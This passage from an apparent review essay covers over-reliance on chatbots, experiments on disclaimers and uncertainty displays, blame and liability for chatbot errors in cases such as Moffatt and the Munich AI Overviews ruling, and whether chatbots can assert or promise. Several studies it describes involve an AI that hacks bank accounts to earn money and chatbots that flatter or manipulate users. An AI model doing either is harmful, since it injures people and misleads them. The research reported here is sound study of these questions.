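| Trip | Pasted long passages five or six times a minute, unedited | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
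| Article and trip | – | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks | Corrected particular words and phrases |
| Ranking | Paused, then questioned the chatbot | – |

In the last pattern, which comes from only nine people, participants noticed that something might be wrong and put their doubts to the chatbot that had made the error. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant argued with the chatbot about its ranking and reported that "it convinced me". Questioning the same chatbot takes almost no effort, but here it had almost no chance of revealing the error. An ordinary chatbot might have changed its answer when challenged, though it might equally have changed a right answer.

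The other patterns are less informative than they seem. The experiment measured over-reliance by counting errors left in the text, so pasting text without editing it is closer to over-reliance itself than to a sign of it. The chatbot also gave false information in every task, so anyone who relied on it heavily was bound to over-rely. With an accurate chatbot, the same habits might just have saved time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have encouraged shortcuts, and that they have too little data to build a system that predicts over-reliance.

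### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Liao and Sundar's check button lowered trust in false answers, but nobody tested it on true ones, so it may only replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both errors in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth got the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer from it.

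These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Advice | Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 34% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 29% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 38% |
| With answer withheld | 42% | 37% |

(Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, the researchers also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance.)

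Highlighting reduced over-reliance by 18 percentage points but increased under-reliance by 14. With a good chatbot, this would lead people to make worse choices overall. If the advice were right in nine out of ten disagreements, people would choose correctly 64% of the time with plain advice and 53% with highlighting. Withholding the answer would also lower the figure, to 59%, although it looks somewhat better in the table.

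The trade-off was even clearer with the jars. When the answer was withheld, the share of people who moved towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. People had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many may not have thought it worth the trouble.

Only the disclaimer reduced both errors, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues combined the two errors in a single ratio, and the disclaimer's improvement on this ratio was just large enough to be statistically significant. But they compared the ratio twelve times across the two tasks, and one such result in twelve could easily be luck. They also told participants not to consult other sources, so a reminder to verify could only make them think again. Whatever its value as a legal defence, a disclaimer under every answer will probably lose its effect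 as people get used to it.

According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the experiment shows that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and that making advice harder to use changes how much people rely on it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The jar results fit the claim about harder-to-use advice well. The claim about warnings fits the results less well, because if the disclaimer had any real effect on the logic questions, it was on behaviour.

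Showing uncertainty can even discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong, and let them search the web. Participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word. The scores for each step led people to search less and open fewer links, as if the answer had already been checked. The scores for each word made people agree with the model more often, whereas highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment made people follow the model less. Perhaps marking some words as doubtful makes the rest look certain. None of the three displays reliably made people more accurate.

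### Help that adapts to the user's trust

A single intervention is unlikely to suit both people who trust an AI too much and people who trust it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested help that changes with the user's trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, decided whether to change their answer, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

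Trust affected both how often people accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones. In one version of the experiment, doctors diagnosed patients with help from a simulated AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

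The researchers then had the AI add reasons for its recommendation when trust was below 5, and reasons against it when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, 30 people answered science questions with this adaptive help and 30 without it:

| Level of trust | Measure | Ordinary help | Adaptive help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
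| Above 8 | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Both error rates added together | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The last two rows matter most. The combined error rate would not have fallen if the added reasons had only made distrustful people accept everything and trusting people reject everything. In the experiments with a simulated AI, adapting the explanation generally worked better than giving the same kind every time. A ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds when trust was low did not help.

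The size of the benefit is uncertain. The adaptive help could itself change people's trust, so the moments of low or high trust may have involved different kinds of people and questions in each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which chatbot users rarely do.

This method requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's record of right and wrong answers and other features of the interaction, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. A chatbot could ask users to rate their trust after every reply, but many people would probably find that more tiresome than checking the answer.

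## Who is held responsible for what a chatbot says

Suppose the woman with the dog puts her question to a chatbot on the ferry company's own website. A developer trained the chatbot's language model, and the ferry company put the chatbot on its site without giving it the rules on pets. The chatbot replies that dogs can travel. She doesn't phone to check, the crew turn her away at the port, and she loses her £200.

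The developer, the ferry company and the woman all helped to cause the loss, because it wouldn't have happened if any one of them had acted differently. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. The test is so easy to meet that the friend who gave her the dog also counts as a cause.

People usually blame someone only if they did something wrong and could have known better. The ferry company fits this description best, since it knew its own rules and could easily have tested the chatbot on them. The developer knew that its model sometimes guesses but knew nothing about this ferry. The woman is hard to blame at all if the chatbot gets only 2% of such questions wrong, because the trouble of phoning to check would then outweigh the benefit on average.

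Liability doesn't always follow blame. A neighbour who recommended vinegar for descaling probably owes nothing even if the advice was bad, but an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if it trained the employee well.

### Whom people blame

YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets about wrong information from companies' chatbots. Its article is undated but describes a 2024 airline chatbot case as recent, so the survey is probably from about that year. Asked who was most to blame, 54% of respondents named the company using the chatbot, 26% the developer and 3% the customer, while 3% thought nobody was to blame.

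Overall, 71% of respondents thought companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information from their chatbots, only slightly fewer than for customer service staff (76%) or websites (79%). The figure for chatbots was 81% in Great Britain, 64% in Germany and 57% in France. France also had the lowest figure for websites (67%), so the French may be less inclined to hold companies responsible for incorrect information, whatever its source.

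The survey applies well to the ferry company's chatbot but less well to ChatGPT, where one firm both develops and offers the chatbot. YouGov also gives no figure for how many people would blame the chatbot itself.

In experiments, people do blame the AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. In other versions the user orders the hacking, or the human and the AI swap roles. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

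| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking | Blame for giving it | Blame for hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make money by hacking | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Human | 57 | 87 |
| Make money | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 26 | 94 |

People blamed a human more than an AI for the same act in all four comparisons. A human who hacked on orders received a blame score of 87, while an AI that did so received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI under orders has little freedom to refuse. Separate groups, recruited for different studies, judged the original and swapped stories, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much.

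The AI still got more blame than its user when the user had asked only for money (74 compared with 50). A chatbot's false answer is most like this version, because the user asks an innocent question and the program supplies the harmful part. The resemblance is loose, though, since hacking a bank is a crime and a wrong answer about dogs is normally just an error.

Two of the studies added more parties to the story. When the story included a developer that had released the system without proper safety tests, people rated the developer as a major cause of the losses. Their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed. People rated the developer about the same whether it had skipped the tests or run them and ignored the results. When the story split the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user who had asked only for money was 28, down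 from 50 in the earlier study.

Participants blamed the user less when they could also blame the developer, even though they rated each party on a separate scale and did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. How much people blame a user seems to depend partly on who else the story mentions. A news report about "a chatbot's mistake" may leave readers with a different view of the user than one that names the developer, the company and the supplier of its data.

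### When a person and an AI work together

A company's chatbot often works alongside an employee, who may answer harder questions or approve its replies. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with a total of 1,801 participants, on how people divide responsibility in such a pair. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending customers more than they could repay. One member was always human, and the other was either human or an AI. Nothing in the story indicated which member had made the mistake.

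Participants divided the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more of it to the first team member. In some versions, they imagined being that team member.

| Experiment | First team member | Share when paired with a human | Share when paired with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Participant | 41 | 48 |
| 2, serious error | Employee | 51 | 65 |
| 2, filing error | Employee | 54 | 65 |
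| 3 | Participant | 48 | 59 |
| 4 | Participant | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | Employee | 55 | 64 |

Participants assigned a person 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when that person was paired with an AI. They did this even when the person was themselves, although people usually prefer to blame someone else.

Part of the difference may come from the human pairs. When two employees make a mistake and nobody knows whose it was, the obvious answer is to split the responsibility evenly, and most ratings were fairly close to the middle. In the version with the serious error, ratings for the pairs with an AI were about twice as spread out as those for the human pairs (a standard deviation of 23 points compared with 11). People evidently disagreed about the AI much more than the averages suggest.

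Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to autonomy. In the second experiment, participants saw the human employee as freer to act than the AI, and this difference accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But they rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have called the employee free because they had just held him responsible. The researchers also hadn't registered their predictions in advance.

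A smaller study found less agreement about who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a neutral reply and a manipulative one. In the manipulative replies, the chatbot flattered the user, for example, or claimed an authority it didn't have. Some participants held companies and developers responsible, some the model and some the users, and they often described responsibility as shared or unclear. Perhaps YouGov's respondents would have done the same if the survey hadn't asked who was *most* to blame.

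The studies conflict in two places, though one of these conflicts is mostly superficial. YouGov's respondents hardly ever blamed the customer, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants shifted responsibility towards the human. But the human in the loan team is an employee doing the company's work. The equivalent at the ferry company would be the person who looks after the chatbot, not the woman with the dog.

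The other conflict is harder to explain. People blamed an AI that hacked a bank more than they blamed its user, but they usually gave an AI in a loan team less than half of the responsibility. It may matter that the hacking story made clear who did the harm and the loan story didn't. People might blame an AI when they know it was at fault and blame the human more when they aren't sure, but neither set of experiments tested this. When a chatbot on a website gives a wrong answer, everyone can see where the answer came from, so many people might blame the chatbot. That would do little to help a customer get her money back.

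### The airline and its chatbot

Air Canada's chatbot promised a discount to a passenger who was booking a flight because of a family emergency, and the airline later refused to honour it. In the resulting case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as Schneier and Sanders (2026) recount in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* The Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline just as responsible for its chatbot's words as for the rest of its website. YouGov's respondents took roughly the same view.

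If the airline had won, the passenger would have had a claim against a program with no money. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI system as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company is liable for the mistakes of people it hires to write its summaries. If it could escape that liability by using a program, it would have a reason to replace the writers even if the program were worse. This argument about incentives is good whether or not a chatbot can be at fault.

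The law could still create separate entities of this kind. In July 2026, Delaware officials proposed a new legal form, the AIC, that would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A customer could presumably sue such a firm, but whether she recovered anything would depend on the firm's assets.

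### Disclaimers and the reasonable reader

Most of the other prominent cases were brought by people or companies that an AI system had described falsely. They sued to protect their reputations, and their claims don't require anyone to have bought or booked something because of the false statement. Courts in these cases have to consider how readers would understand the statement, and the companies being sued point to their disclaimers.

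In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued over false statements ChatGPT made about him. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence. A Delaware judge, Adams (2026), discusses the decision in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google relied on the decision, and its lawyers read it as containing two tests: whether a reasonable reader would have been misled in the circumstances, and whether the person who received the statement believed it. The evidence in Walters's case confirmed that users had seen disclaimers, and the Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in those circumstances couldn't have believed the false statements.

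The disclaimers also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Walters argued that OpenAI had been reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. But he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

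That requirement is hard to meet for statements that no employee wrote or read. OpenAI knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false, but not which ones. A company in this position can nearly always plead ignorance of a particular falsehood until somebody complains about it.

Google had less success in Munich. In January 2026, a search for a German publishing house and the word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. The program had confused the publisher with other companies.

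According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), lawyers for the publisher and its sister company complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. At some point the overviews changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

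On 28 May 2026 the court nevertheless barred Google from repeating most of the claims (case 26 O 869/26), with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The texts were gone, but nothing prevented the program from producing them again. The court had three main reasons for holding Google directly liable, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overview was in Google's own words, it included claims that no source had made, and treating overviews like search results would leave victims without a remedy, since the websites behind the summary hadn't made the false claims.

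German courts had previously protected search engines from most claims of this kind. A search engine that just lists other people's pages is liable only after someone has notified it of a clear violation, because a duty to check everything would make the internet unusable. As Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, the Munich court found that overviews did not need this protection, since people can find their way around the internet with ordinary links.

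Google also argued that users could check the linked sources and knew that AI information "should not be blindly trusted". According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court answered that the overview was understandable on its own and gave no sign that its content might be unreliable. The court compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if the full article would have corrected the misunderstanding. It also said overviews would be much less useful if people generally recognised them as unreliable. Google assumed that users would read the sources, although people read summaries to avoid doing so.

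The links might not have helped readers much in checking the answers. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi for the *New York Times*, in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers.

The two courts differed on more than the reader:

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | Munich judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the statement appeared | ChatGPT | Summary above search results |
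| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Full exchange before the ruling | Interim proceedings with a hearing |
| What a reasonable reader would do | Not believe the statement in those circumstances | Take the summary at face value |
| Result | OpenAI not liable | Google must stop making the claims |

The decisions don't strictly contradict each other, even in how they treat the reader. The Georgia court had evidence about the warnings on ChatGPT. The overviews reproduced in the Munich judgment are labelled as AI-written, but their text has no warning about errors. Someone who looks up a publisher on a search engine may also be less prepared for invented facts than someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot.

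Google has since been displaying the warning "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" (quoted in Boyd, 2026, *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*). Boyd, a philosopher, doesn't think such a warning removes responsibility. He imagines asking a friend the way to a restaurant. The friend gives confident directions, adds that he is only human and nobody is perfect, and turns out to be completely wrong. Boyd thinks the friend still owes him an apology, because everyone already knows that people make mistakes, and saying so doesn't tell the listener anything about these directions.

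A warning under every answer also can't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears with both. It could still make readers more cautious in general, but Liao and Sundar's warning icon made no difference to trust, and Bo and colleagues' disclaimer helped only with the logic questions.

The evidence on how readers behave is closer to the Munich court's view. But a "reasonable reader" is a legal standard, and a court may expect more care than most people take. The Georgia decision also depended on its particular circumstances, so other companies can't be sure that a disclaimer will protect them.

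Boyd also argues that technology companies can't disclaim responsibility for a chatbot's output as other people's content and also defend it as protected speech. Google took the first position on its overviews, and Character Technologies, which a family sued after a teenager's suicide, took the second on its chatbot. In Boyd's view, if a chatbot produces speech of its own, the company is responsible for it, and if it merely passes on the work of others, the company owes something to the people who wrote it. The dilemma is real, but the two companies were in separate disputes, so neither had necessarily contradicted itself.

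### After the Munich judgment

Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google said it would appeal, so the judgment was not final in June. No appeal decision appears to have become public by early December.

Another German court has already followed the judgment. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who was formerly a professor at a university hospital. In August 2026 a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers, produced for his name and the German word for suspension from work. The answer said he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment disputes, but all of this concerned a different professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day. Google replied that it would take no action, and a lawyer's letter didn't change that. On 24 September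 the regional court in Aachen barred Google from repeating the claims.

The Aachen court held that Google was responsible because it provided the AI search, and stressed that the doctor had told the company about the error twice. The court added that Google could easily have checked, because its own AI would have recognised the statements as false if given the doctor's objections. This isn't a very safe way to check a complaint, because a chatbot may withdraw a true statement when someone objects to it. A professor who really had a conviction might succeed in the same way. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

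Vetrugno lists three other German decisions that point in the same direction but rest on different laws. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had made up, a Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle under competition law, and a court in Hamm relied on the law against unfair competition. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question for the whole country. A Berlin court, however, rejected a trademark claim over AI search results about "scent twins", perfumes that smell like better-known ones. It also rejected an unfair competition claim because the parties weren't competitors, as kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports.

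In the main US case to watch, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements from its AI products between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal conviction. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling decides very little about who is right.

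Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable person would rely on the statements. Adams put off deciding this because nothing before the court showed which disclaimers readers had seen. She also pointed out that a claimant in Delaware doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statement, whereas Google read the Georgia case as requiring that proof. Starbuck alleges that he complained to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that, Google will find it harder than OpenAI did to claim ignorance.

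Some of Starbuck's other allegations rely on the chatbot's statements about itself. He alleges that it said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this program after describing at length how often it was wrong. Adams allowed the allegations to stand for now because the program might have had such information. The chatbot's statements are very weak evidence, since a language model can produce an exact seven-digit number as easily as a wrong birthday, and the exactness doesn't make the number more likely to be right.

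*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary from September, takes up the alleged admission of bias. No further ruling in the case appears to have become public since July. The next step is for the two sides to gather evidence, which should at least show what disclaimers Google displayed and what it did with Starbuck's complaints.

A similar case is under way in Illinois. James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A judge let part of the case proceed in September. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint, filed in October, accuses Google of continuing to publish false claims long after he told the company they were wrong. No jury has considered his allegations.

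Complaints matter in nearly all of these cases, though for different reasons. In the United States, a complaint can help prove that the company knew a statement was false. The Munich court held Google liable for the overview as its own statement, so it didn't need a complaint, although it would have needed one for an ordinary search result. Anyone who finds a false statement about himself would do well to save a copy and write to the company at once, because the next search may produce something different.

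### What liability would change

Schneier and Sanders welcome the Munich judgment because they expect it to make companies reduce their errors. They estimate that Google's overviews contain 16,000 mistakes every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. That is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview. Most mistakes also damage nobody's reputation, but even a tiny fraction of the estimated number would lead to a great many lawsuits.

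A chatbot can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, but users then lose many right answers too, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation. A company worried only about defamation could withhold much less, for example by switching off summaries for searches that combine a person's or company's name with a word such as "scam" or "convicted". Users would still get answers about ferries and coffee machines. Liability to users for every wrong answer would be far more expensive. Schneier and Sanders accept that some products, such as AI lawyers and doctors, might then no longer be profitable.

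For now, *Moffatt* is the only case here about a customer who received a false promise. It suggests that a Canadian ferry company would be responsible for what the chatbot on its website told the woman with the dog. If she had asked ChatGPT instead, none of these rulings would settle whether she could recover her £200. The defamation cases wouldn't apply to her, because they concern people whom a chatbot described falsely.

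These courts had to decide which company, if any, was responsible for the words, and the result depended on the country and the kind of claim. They could decide this without settling whether the chatbot itself had asserted anything. The Munich court called the overview Google's "own statements", which was enough for the publishers to know whom to hold responsible.

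## Whether a chatbot can assert, promise or apologise

After the crew turn her away at the port, the woman with the dog complains to the chatbot on the ferry company's website. The reply includes an apology and a promise to refund her £200 within five days. The money never arrives because the company doesn't give refunds in such cases. A court might make the company pay anyway, as a tribunal did with Air Canada, but it could do so without deciding whether anyone had promised her anything or apologised to her.

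Philosophers have mostly approached this question through assertion, which means putting a statement forward as true and so becoming answerable for it. Liao and Sundar's chatbot said that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, which at least looks like an assertion. That claim and the promised refund are useful test cases because most theories explain one better than the other.

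### Speaking as acting

In lectures in 1955, the philosopher J. L. Austin argued that people often use words to do something rather than to describe something. Saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married, and somebody who says "I bet you five pounds it rains" has made a bet. Austin came to think that stating a fact is also an act, and philosophers now call all of these speech acts.

Austin described two ways a speech act can fail without anyone saying anything false. In a "misfire", someone says the words but the act never takes place. If a man who already has a wife says "I do" to another woman, he doesn't marry her. In an "abuse", the act takes place but is hollow. Someone who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, and the lender can hold him to it.

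A repairman who apologises without meaning it has still admitted the mistake. The customer can remind him of it later, or complain that he wasn't sincere. If the chatbot's apology to the man with the coffee machine misfired, nobody has apologised to him, so he can't complain that the apology was insincere.

Which kind of failure it was depends on what it takes to perform a speech act, such as asserting, promising or apologising. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements over what language and cognition are, so more experiments alone probably won't settle these disputes.

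### The case that chatbots assert

The simplest argument for crediting a chatbot with knowledge and purposes is that anyone can see it answer questions correctly, such as what the capital of France is. Answering questions reliably normally takes knowledge, and answering is something one does on purpose, so it is reasonable to credit the chatbot with both unless there is strong evidence against it. Critics reply that calling its output an "answer" in the full sense already assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

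Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three more specific reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots can assert, though they don't accept it. Developers train chatbots to give correct information, so informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and storytelling, and people don't call a false sentence in a story a hallucination. Finally, after making a claim, chatbots behave much as people expect a speaker to. They give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it if it turns out to be wrong, though they may also withdraw a true one.

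Many objections concern the mental states that assertion seems to require of a speaker, who must understand the sentence, be able to believe or disbelieve it, and intend to communicate it. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't understand causal relations and therefore can't understand other minds, which he thinks speech acts require. Other critics point out that no step in producing a token involves a belief or an intention. As anotherpanacea replies in *Denotation Without Answerability*, no step in the firing of a neuron does either, and people still have both.

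The philosophers Cappelen and Dever suspect that current theories of assertion depend too much on accidental features of human speakers. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to produce a less human-centred theory and show that it is better. They also doubt that such a theory would count today's chatbots as full speakers.

If chatbots do assert, the ginger claim is a false assertion, which fits the way people talk ("it told me ginger works better"). The refund is less straightforward, because even if the chatbot can make promises, a promise normally binds only whoever makes it, and the chatbot has no money. If a stranger in the ferry terminal promised her £200, the company would not owe her the money.

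### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that chatbots can't assert, and their argument doesn't depend on showing that chatbots lack understanding. They regard assertion as a social practice with rules, in which speakers who break the rules face sanctions. To take part, a system must produce output whose function is to describe the world. A model that has only learned to predict text fails this test, but one that developers have also trained to be accurate may pass. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, which requires three things, as Williams and Bayne explain:

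- Listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, at least in principle. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to these assessments, because people's ratings of their answers shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. It would probably be bad only for a chatbot that was conscious or cared about something, and they doubt that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

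They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The thermometer responds to complaints, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and its readings still don't seem to be assertions.

Some human speakers also appear to have nothing to lose. A dying man who tells a nurse where he hid his savings won't suffer if she later finds he was wrong, yet he has surely asserted something. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he still cares whether she believes him, or that he has spent his life in a practice where his credibility mattered to him. The second reply would loosen their condition, but a chatbot would still fail it.

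On this view, nobody asserted that ginger works better than chemotherapy. The text is false, and a patient who believes it may die, but there is no speaker to accuse of carelessness. The argument seems to apply at least as well to promises. A promise gives the other person the right to complain if the promiser doesn't keep it, but a chatbot loses nothing when someone complains. The woman can still ask the company for her money, but she would have to base her claim on something other than a promise by the chatbot.

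### Speaking for a company

A ferry company that uses a chatbot to deal with customers may make promises through it, whether or not the program understands them. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whom Williams and Bayne discuss, compares a machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. The father is responsible for what she says in the shop.

This theory fits the refund very well, but not the ginger claim. No doctor or manager at the company behind a general-purpose chatbot wrote, read or believes that claim. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with such chatbots have nobody in the father's position.

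Williams and Bayne also see a problem when the chatbot has a clear principal. A chatbot composes its own sentences, unlike someone who only reads out another person's script. A representative who is free to choose the words makes claims about what the principal thinks or wants. If the chatbot is this kind of representative, it needs the understanding and intentions that the theory was supposed not to require.

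Even a willing company may not be able to take over every commitment the chatbot seems to make. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr points out that assertions and promises create duties to particular people. If a neighbour promises to mow a woman's lawn and doesn't, she can complain in a way that others on the street can't. Löhr imagines a chatbot that gives a user in Amsterdam the starting time of a film in Hong Kong and then promises to be more careful in future. He argues that treating the chatbot as somebody's representative doesn't fill the responsibility gap. He thinks either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility that includes them, and he prefers the second option.

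If a chatbot promises a customer a £200 refund, the company can owe the money, so there is no obvious problem about who is responsible for keeping the promise. A chatbot's promise to be more careful is harder for the company to take on. The company can improve the program, but that isn't quite the same as whoever made the mistake taking more care. A broader notion of responsibility wouldn't change this unless chatbots also responded differently to being held responsible.

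### Playing along

Fintan Mallory, another philosopher whom Williams and Bayne discuss, suggests that users treat a chatbot as a fictional speaker. They needn't believe the fiction to find it useful. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) compares this to telling a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there. Neither person believes there is a hunter in the sky, but the friend finds the right stars. Similarly, a user can treat the output "Paris is the capital of France" as if someone had asserted it, and then consider whether it is true.

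The theory is reasonable when applied to ginger, as long as the user remembers to ask that last question. A patient who gives up chemotherapy is no longer pretending. The theory helps very little with the refund. If the woman and the chatbot only pretend that someone has made a promise, she is not owed any real money. She might still learn something about the company's policy from the message, but in this case it was wrong about that too.

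Williams and Bayne object that the theory treats chatbots and calculators alike, because a user could pretend that either was speaking. They think a chatbot really is more like a human speaker than a calculator is, not just more convincing when a user pretends it is speaking.

### An early form of assertion

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions". When a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the words, what her parents know, or the rules she is supposed to follow. They compare her to a child who can take a few unsteady steps but can't walk properly yet. In their view, the ability to assert develops gradually, and a chatbot has some of it.

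Williams and Bayne use this idea to reinterpret the objections. A model that has learned only from text may lack a full grasp of "red", but a blind person can also understand part of its meaning. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that track whether a statement is true, and altering these patterns made the models treat false statements as true. These patterns are at least somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne accept that models are unreliable at reasoning about other minds, but point out that toddlers are too. They also take Butlin and Viebahn's mixed results on sanctions as a sign that chatbots partly qualify.

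A later experiment found similarly mixed evidence that models grasp what assertion requires of a speaker. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, since it may be raining without the speaker believing it. But it is absurd to assert, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment.

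The models mostly recognised this. When they reasoned before answering, the worksheet story raised their acceptance of the odd sentences by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 points for ordinary ones. But their judgements were inconsistent. When asked what someone would say if they had evidence of rain but believed it was dry, the models chose only "It isn't raining". Yet when asked separately who might say the odd sentence, they included this person. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about a famous paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. Eleven of the 12 models were open-weight, so the strongest models may do better.

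If the ginger claim is a proto-assertion, a user can correct it, much as a parent tells a toddler that the dinosaur in the picture is really a rhinoceros. An important difference is that people ask chatbots about cancer, and chatbots answer in the style of an oncologist.

The refund is a harder test. Williams and Bayne quote two other philosophers, Green and Michel, who argue that acts such as promising and betting don't come in degrees. On that view, the woman either has a promise of £200 or she doesn't. This doesn't refute Williams and Bayne's claim, which is only about assertion, but it does suggest that "a bit of a promise" would be an unsatisfactory answer to a customer.

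### Trust that someone can betray

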